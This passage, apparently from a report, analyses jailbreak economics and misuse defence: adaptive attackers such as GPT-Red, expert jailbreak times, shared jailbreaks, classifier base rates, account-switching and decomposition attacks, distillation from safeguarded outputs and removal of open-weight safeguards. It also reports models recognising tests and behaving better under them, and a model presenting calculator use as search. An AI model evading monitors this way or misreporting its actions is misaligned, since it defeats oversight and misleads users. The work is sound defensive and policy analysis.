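Some adaptive attacks need very little feedback. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search whose only feedback is whether the service blocked each message. The search triggers a large number of blocks, so a provider that looks at an account's whole record has a chance to stop it, while one that judges each message separately probably doesn't.

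OpenAI has built its own adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, described in Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trains it against defending models that learn at the same time. Training rewards GPT-Red for causing a real failure, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their task. In a test of indirect prompt injection on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded in only a small share of them.

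A trial on a vending machine run by an AI agent shows how practice can help an attacker. GPT-Red rehearsed in a simulation and then attacked the real machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker with an account can rehearse on a public chatbot in much the same way.

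GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol on 0.05% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 10,000. OpenAI measured this rate on its own model, which it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with unfamiliar methods might do better. Getting a model to explain a weapon over many messages is a different task from injecting instructions, and its success rate could be higher or lower.

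### How long experts take

Human experts are adaptive attackers too, and the time they need is another measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that AISI had jailbroken every frontier model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. On some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

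More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and Davies attributed the improvement in resistance to engineering effort. FAR.AI's results fit this, since Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3 in every domain except biology.

GPT-5.5 allows the most direct comparison between expert and fixed attacks. FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 combinations on that model and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. Timing may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's finding. AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Even so, a test in which fixed attacks fail is only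 weak evidence that a patient expert would fail too.

The same pattern appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a kind of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years to do that. Yet Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, from the same system card, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent is a security vendor with an interest in the subject, but OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate AISI's success. The jailbreaks worked for long hacking tasks and seemed not to reduce the model's performance on public security tests, so there was little sign of a jailbreak tax.

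OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, so its clean result may partly reflect those fixes. AISI might still succeed if it tried again, since each earlier round had produced something new.

Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, much longer than the hours AISI took. Several factors may explain the difference. AISI attacked versions that OpenAI had not finished protecting, its staff have done this for years, and the published times may cover only the quickest successes. It's hard to say how much each factor contributes without a record of the failed attempts.

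If an expert charged $150 an hour, a rate invented for illustration, six hours of work would cost $900 and three weeks of full-time work would cost $18,000. The second figure is close to FAR.AI's bound only by coincidence, since one is a price for labour and the other for API calls. A criminal gang or a well-funded militant group could afford either of these two amounts. Most people acting alone could not, though they would need less money if they had the skill themselves or could switch to a weaker model.

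A claim from July 2026 that a single technique worked on all the leading models remains unverified. None of the combinations FAR.AI tested that month was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests may not have included that technique.

### What sharing does to the price

All these prices are for finding a jailbreak. Using someone else's costs almost nothing, so the cost per attacker is the price of the search divided by the number of people who use the jailbreak. If it costs $14,200 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14.20 each. They also don't need the finder's skill. A defence that relies on jailbreaks being expensive to find works against the person who pays for the search, but it works against everyone else only while the method stays private.

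A few dedicated people do much of the work of developing and spreading jailbreaks. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and traced them to 131 communities. Over that year, the prompts moved from forums towards websites that collect prompts of all kinds, where people who aren't jailbreaking hobbyists could find them. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had stayed online for over 240 days.

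Those figures describe an earlier generation of chatbots, most of which lacked today's classifiers, so a public jailbreak against a well-defended model probably stops working sooner now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a company can usually fix a jailbreak it knows about.

The cost of a jailbreak per user depends as much on how long it works as on how much it cost to find. Suppose a jailbreak cost $14,200 to find and 50 new people use it each day. If the developer fixes it after 20 days, 1,000 people will have used it, at a cost of $14.20 each. If the developer fixes it after two days, only 100 people will have used it, at $142 each.

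A fix often makes an attack technique less reliable without eliminating it. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and OpenAI reports that the same method works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. If the rate were 5%, for example, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 40% of the time. A user would then need a dozen or so messages instead of one, which would annoy a hobbyist but wouldn't stop anyone with a serious purpose.

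Publishing a jailbreak lets anyone use it with little effort but also alerts the developer, so people with the most dangerous aims have a reason to keep theirs secret. The Cognitive Revolution's notes compare jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about and that hackers hoard because each use risks exposing them. The Boko Haram trainers described earlier shared their methods inside the organisation rather than posting them where a developer would see them, so many fighters benefited from the effort of developing each method. The forum studies can't count private jailbreaks like these, so they probably understate how long the most dangerous ones last.

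## Working out what a billion users do to small error rates

The arithmetic of retrying also applies to the combined messages of everyone who uses a service. A billion users who each send 25 messages a week send about 2.5 million messages a minute, which would take one person sending a message every ten seconds more than nine months.

The resulting figure of 25 billion messages a week is invented but realistic. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion a week in mid-2025, according to the software vendor Elfsight. A year later, the service had close to a billion weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI also found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start.

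### Failures too rare for a test to find

If this service gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100 million messages, it gives 250 a week. Most people who get one will do nothing with it, but if one in 1,000 of them meant harm, the service would help about 13 such people a year.

Before release, a developer tests 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is one in 100 million, the test had only a 0.01% chance of finding one, so the clean result provides almost no information about failures this rare. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would produce about 7.5 million failures a week. Nobody expects a rate that high, but the test doesn't rule it out. Lowering the limit to one in 100 million would take about 300 million prompts without a failure.

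Even the weak limit assumes that the test prompts resemble what people will really send. The real rate is probably lower than the test suggests if the developer picked unusually hard prompts, but it could be much higher if users send a kind of request that the test left out. The model may also recognise the test, and might then behave better than it would in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

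Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid much of this problem by replaying real conversations (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). They take recent ChatGPT conversations, delete the old model's last reply in each, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count how often the new replies break the rules. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared their predictions with what happened after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which is good for this kind of forecast.

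The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was much further off. The replay predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times in 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000. On the example service, that means 8.8 million incidents a week instead of the predicted 425,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service.

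OpenAI also says that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would still occur about 125,000 times a week on the example service. The replayed conversations left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. A careful attacker has good reason to be in one of those groups, so replay is probably better at measuring ordinary misbehaviour than deliberate misuse.

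Most tests also ask each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its most likely reply. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each question, it answered 74.0% of the questions harmfully at least once.

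Some of that jump could come from the automated judge. If it wrongly marked just one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the questions would appear to fail even if the model never did. But the same paper found that harmless-looking changes of wording, like those real users naturally make, also matter a great deal. The researchers had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording, but a 19% chance with the worst rewrite.

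### Forecasting beyond the test

If a test can't be large enough to contain the rare failures, the developer can try to predict them from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses a method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

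Instead of recording whether each test query failed, they measured how close it came. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%, not zero. The method then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test set.
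2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what fraction of the test queries score at least that high.
4. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed.

The last step gives

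$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

where a is negative, so the score climbs steadily as n grows. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that whenever the number of queries rises tenfold, the power of ten in the worst query's probability shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should keep shrinking by a third.

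| One query in | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Testing each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing, but a million queries would probably include one that works about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among as many as 90,000 others. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average miss was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts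 must have been very wrong, but the probabilities were so small that even these misses were tiny in absolute terms. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence, because they could calculate it from the model's own probabilities without sampling. But someone looking for instructions would accept many other sentences. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and checked for a keyword instead, and the forecasts of the worst query were off by only about a factor of 1.5.

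The largest deployment in these experiments was 500,000 queries, and the example service handles 50,000 times as many messages every week. But the size of the extrapolation depends on how many of those messages resemble the test queries. If one message in a million asks for dangerous help, the service gets 25,000 such requests a week, or 1.3 million a year, which isn't far beyond the range that Jones and colleagues checked.

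The more serious problem is that real requests don't all come from one source. In the original experiment, one model wrote both the test queries and the deployment queries from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and scored each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

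They attribute this partly to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from an automated search for attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, whereas a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the line fitted to its scores described only the ordinary prompts. A more careful fit would not help, because scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to scores on the unusual ones. A second cause is that the scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line.

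Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast is accurate. In their password experiment, fine-tuning small models this way reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the chance of a leak. But training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, as they acknowledge, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one particular sentence. They made an unsafe copy of the model, sampled replies from it, and corrected for how much more likely the copy was than the original to give each reply. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original, but it requires access to the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. Using 30% of their reworded questions, they did well at predicting the highest probability of a harmful reply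 among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because they split the rewordings at random and versions of the same question presumably ended up in both groups.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour without extrapolating. The method keeps the worst-scoring prompts, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. The method works through an ordinary chat interface with as few as 200 queries. However, the prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and the experiments measured overlong and repetitive replies, not dangerous ones. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities aren't estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

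No published forecast covers adaptive attackers, and Jones and colleagues excluded them from their experiments. Forecasts of this kind are therefore most useful for predicting failures among the careless majority of users. A developer should believe a forecast that predicts trouble, but should trust a reassuring one much less.

### Why most flags are wrong

A provider that can't prevent every failure can still look for dangerous messages as they arrive. Suppose one message in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. These rates are invented, and a classifier that achieved them would be very good. In a week with 25 billion messages, it would flag 23,750 of the 25,000 dangerous ones and about 12.5 million harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of the messages it flagged would be dangerous.

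Security researchers call the failure to expect this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that people in the field still underestimate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a case in which researchers made this mistake while building a detector for malicious computer commands. The detector produced far more false alarms than they expected, and they worked out why only later.

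The calculation is easier to follow as odds:

$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{1}{999{,}999} \times \frac{0.95}{0.0005} \approx \frac{1}{526}$$

The first fraction is how rare dangerous messages are, and the second is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a dangerous message than a harmless one. A flag from this classifier raises the odds that a message is dangerous 1,900-fold, but those odds start at one to a million. For half its flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in every million harmless messages.

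Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% barely changes the odds that a flag is correct, whereas halving the false-positive rate doubles them. *HALLMARK* (2026) found the same trade-off in a lower-stakes setting, where language models check whether citations are genuine. If 2% of citations are fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine, and some models that catch more fakes have an even smaller share of correct flags. Because the base rate doesn't change which detector is better, a benchmark can rank classifiers correctly without showing what share of their flags will be correct.

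Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it only withholds the reply, a typical user will lose a reply to a false flag about once every 80 weeks, which most people would tolerate. If it bans the account or calls the police, more than 99% of the people it acts against will have done nothing wrong.

### Checking twice and judging accounts

A cheap classifier can pass its flags to a slower, more thorough one. Suppose the second reads the whole conversation and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones (these rates are also invented). That leaves 21,375 true flags and 125,000 false ones, so about 15% are right. Because the second classifier checks only 0.05% of messages, it could cost 100 times as much per message as the first and add only 5% to the total cost.

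It also makes human review possible. At five minutes each, the original 12.5 million flags would need about 26,000 full-time reviewers, while the remaining 146,000 would need about 300.

These gains depend on the two classifiers making different mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a virologist's question about transmission. If the second classifier kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, 2.5 million would be left, and fewer than 1% of the remaining flags would be correct.

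Another approach is to judge accounts rather than individual messages. Suppose the 25,000 dangerous messages come from 2,500 accounts that send ten each, and the billion honest accounts send 25 harmless messages each. The provider reviews an account only when the classifier has flagged several of its messages in a week. If false flags fall at random, an honest account has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of getting two and a 1 in 3.5 million chance of getting three. Nearly every dangerous account gets at least three.

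| What the provider reviews | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every flagged message | 23,750 | 12.5 million | 0.2% |
| Messages that a second check confirms | 21,375 | 125,000 | 15% |
| Accounts with two or more flags | 2,500 | 74,000 | 3% |
| Accounts with three or more flags | 2,500 | 285 | 90% |
| Accounts with three or more flags, if a million honest users draw flags often | 2,500 | 13,500 | 16% |

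Going from two flags to three greatly improves the result, but the last row is more realistic. False flags aren't random, because some people's jobs lead them to ask alarming questions. The row assumes that one honest user in 1,000 (such as a nurse, chemist or security engineer) has 2% of their messages flagged. This hardly changes the classifier's average error rate, but almost all the wrongly suspected users now come from this small group.

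A single summary score can hide such a difference. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models find malicious employees in the records of an invented company. Two models got identical scores for their final verdicts, though one had escalated three people for review and the other 41.

Judging accounts also fails against attackers who keep switching accounts. If the same 2,500 attackers sent each message from a new account, no account would collect a second flag, and the three-flag rule would catch nobody. Resellers and unlinked identities, described earlier, make switching fairly easy. Decomposition also defeats the rule.

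### What averages hide

A failure rate of one in 100 million is an average across all users, and it can be inaccurate for a particular group. Suppose safeguards are weaker in one language that accounts for 1% of messages, so that the model fails there once in a million messages. That language would produce 250 failures a week, about as many as all other languages combined. The overall rate would still be only one in 50 million.

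A test would probably miss this. If its 10,000 prompts followed the real mix of languages, only 100 would be in the weak one, and from 100 clean results the developer could conclude only that the failure rate there is probably below about 3%. The developer can fix this by running many tests in each language, however few people use it, but has to know which groups to test separately. Languages are easy to list, but people in very long conversations, or people who write in slang or code, are harder to identify in advance.

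The mix of users changes over time. OpenAI reports that over the past year the share of ChatGPT messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country. Failure rates also change, even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts during that time, which confounds the comparison.

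A failure rate depends on both the model and what people send it, which can change overnight. The sharpest changes would come from a jailbreak that spreads. Suppose 200,000 people try a new one on the day it goes viral, and it works three times in ten. The service gives 60,000 harmful answers that day, which would have taken more than four years at the old rate of 250 a week. A pre-release estimate can't include this, because the jailbreak didn't exist when the developer ran the test.

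### What the defender gains from scale

The same surge is also easy to notice, because the retry formula works for the defender too. If the provider's monitoring recognises only one in 1,000 uses of a new jailbreak, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one in the first 1,000 uses and a 99% chance in the first 5,000. A viral jailbreak would reach 5,000 uses within an hour or so. Even if the provider overlooks a single flag among 12.5 million, it is likely to notice thousands of accounts sending the same strange text in one afternoon.

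The same monitoring has only a 2% chance of catching a group that keeps a jailbreak private, as the Boko Haram trainers did, and uses it 20 times.

A large service also collects more examples to learn from. If the careful second check and human reviewers confirm most of the 21,375 true flags, the provider gains thousands of new examples of attacks every week, along with 125,000 harmless messages that both classifiers wrongly flagged. The harmless messages may be more valuable, since false positives are the harder problem. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would need about 19 years to collect as many as the large service does in a week. But the 1,250 dangerous messages that the first classifier misses each week never enter the training data, so the next version may well miss the same kinds.

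Outside evaluators have much less data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish in return for free access. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is close enough for an outside check on common failures, though volunteers' chats probably include few serious attackers.

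Finally, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install updates, a delay that hackers still exploit in other software. But a faulty change also reaches everyone at once. If a hurried fix raised the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, the service would wrongly block another 12.5 million messages a week.

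Trying a change on a small share of users first, as banks do, limits such mistakes, and at this size a small share is enough. One percent of the example service's traffic is 250 million messages a week. If none of them produced a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.2 in 100 million, far lower than any test before release could establish. The bound covers only failures that people or monitoring would recognise, so it excludes harmful answers that look harmless to the monitoring.

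## Accounting for the other models an attacker can use

A provider can monitor only its own service. When its chatbot refuses someone, the provider can't see whether that person gave up or switched to another chatbot. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that refused attackers will probably try several models, so the security of the whole group depends greatly on the weakest models they can reach.

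An attacker who can switch chatbots will pick the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that four chatbots each cost $10,000 to jailbreak and a fifth costs $100. If the first four companies double the cost of jailbreaking theirs, an attacker who knows about the fifth still pays $100. The increase matters only if the fifth chatbot isn't good enough for the job or the attacker can't access it. Switching is also common in practice. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed named six different chatbots.

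### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the hard but harmless parts of malicious tasks to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one. The strong model received only harmless requests, so no jailbreak was necessary.

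One task, with 300 examples, was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which a criminal might slip into software that other people use. The strong model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw. For hacking scripts, which are harder to divide by hand, the weak model generated three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as a guide. The researchers also gave each model the whole job alone, both in one request and in steps, to check that the difference came from combining the models, not from splitting the job.

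| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak model alone, at best | Strong model alone, at best | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit image in an unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

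People usually quote the first row, but the second is a fairer guide to the typical gain, because Mistral 7B could already write a quarter of the programs unaided. In a fourth experiment, the models wrote tweets to turn people against a politician. Combining models helped too, but GPT-4 simulated the people, so this is poor evidence about real voters.

GPT-4 also judged whether the programs and scripts worked, and nobody ran them against a real target. The researchers checked the images by hand. They describe their success rates as a lower bound because they used simple ways of dividing the work, and the rates mostly rose when they used a better strong model or a better weak one. Both kinds of model have improved a lot since 2024.

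Later experiments found the same pattern on other tasks. On the biology questions that Brown and colleagues used, decomposition raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 3.0% to 46.0%, much as it did GPT-5's. The weak partner, a model with 7 billion parameters, did little better than guessing by itself. But Claude and GPT-5 still left more than half of the harmless-looking sub-questions unanswered (Claude answered 42.0% and GPT-5 48.3%), and a provider could log each of those failures.

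How often real attackers combine models is unknown. According to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, estimating this would require private logs. The surveillance platform in Mali is a loose parallel, since Claude helped build it and it runs on local models.

### Training a weak model on a strong one's answers

An attacker who combines models has to keep going back to the strong one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, removed that dependence. They trained open-weight models on a strong model's answers to harmless questions and then tested the trained models on eight chemical weapons tasks. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

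$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{trained}} - m_{\text{weak}}}{m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here m is a model's score. For example, if the weak model scored 1, the strong model 3 and the trained model 1.8, training would have recovered 40% of the gap between the weak and strong models.

After training on a stronger model's answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training it on textbooks or its own answers gave little or no gain, so the stronger model's answers contained something the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Answers from a newer model, Claude Opus 4, raised the figure to 71.1%. Both figures are measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open model closed most of the gap to a system less than a year old, but this doesn't show that it matched Claude Opus 4.

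Safeguards reduced the benefit by about a third. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on harmless ones recovered 33.7%. A classifier system that Anthropic had built for a public demonstration was less effective. It refused 99.92% of the study's first set of harmless chemistry questions, but the researchers still got enough answers from it to match their results with a model without the classifiers.

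The scores came from an automated judge, which agreed with human chemical weapons experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better but caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted. A higher score therefore means that the procedure looked better to the judge, and the effect on someone's chance of succeeding in a laboratory is uncertain. But the attacker keeps the trained model even if the strong model's provider bans their account.

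### How far open-weight models lag

How much an attacker gains from an open-weight model depends on how good the best ones are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability index. It found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 figure was about three months. The gap since January was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

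AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. No one was defending the network, and AISI considers this test the weaker evidence.

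The open models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

These estimates probably understate slightly how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train for and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may have run the open models through services that degrade them, which would exaggerate the difference.

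A sudden advance in closed models can also widen the gap. AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't establish that the gap grew between July and October.

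None of these figures covers biology or chemistry, and AISI cautions against extending its result to other subjects.

### Removing an open model's safeguards

Once anyone can download a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use, put a classifier in front of it, ban users or withdraw it. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), AISI found that a few dozen training examples could remove the safeguards in minutes.

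Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far with limited success. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined five published defences whose designers had assumed that an attacker would retrain the model, and had not tested well-known techniques that need no retraining. Simple attacks got past the defences, though one held up relatively well with an extra layer that the paper proposes.

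Developers can also leave dangerous material out of pre-training so that the model has less to reveal. A 2026 study reported that such a model also resisted later attempts to teach it the material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes this apparent resistance to the mathematical form in which the model stored its parameters rather than to the filtering, and reproduces the effect with few resources in a model trained on unfiltered data.

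Testers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks at first, but complied after being asked a few more times. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it helped develop attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

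The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. But one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Kaunismaa and colleagues used open models from which other people had already removed the refusals.

Running the largest open models still takes expensive hardware or a rented server. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best closed models within a year. A lone attacker with no money may therefore be several months further behind the best closed models than the largest open models are.

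### The argument that blocking adds nothing

The objection that withholding public information protects nobody also applies to information available from other models. If a free open-weight model explains something dangerous as well as a company's chatbot does, anyone the chatbot refuses can use the open model. On this view, the company should count only its marginal risk, the danger its product adds to what already exists.

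Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to assess open-weight releases. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out what risk and defences exist without open models. The analyst then shows what risk the release adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They found too little research at the time to establish the marginal risk for threats such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. They asked for evidence that a release increases risk, which is a reasonable request to make of people who want to restrict it.

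Companies have since adopted marginal risk for their own decisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, calls the approach generally sensible but notes that some companies now measure marginal risk against their competitors' models. Their safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's policy allows such comparisons to justify a release.

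The argument is sound if the alternative is as good, as cheap and as easy to get. Often it isn't. An attacker who moves to a worse tool makes more mistakes and needs more time or skill, so the safeguard still has some effect. For instance, Kaunismaa and colleagues' training closed less than half of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet until they had a better model to learn from.

Delay is also useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the better tools before attackers get them without safeguards. A gap of four to seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but it is much less useful where preparation takes years, as it often does with vaccines. That time also runs out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the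 updates.

Refusals can also expose an attacker. Someone who tries one service after another leaves a trail of suspicious requests, and someone who combines models has to keep sending pieces of the task to the strong model. Providers can learn only a limited amount from this. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* analyses an ideal defender with unlimited computing power and the full history of every account. Whether this defender could stop decomposition without blocking too many honest users depended on how honest requests were spread over accounts. Once the attacker could retry and learn from the results, no favourable cases remained. Blocking can also reduce what defenders see, because someone who moves to an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

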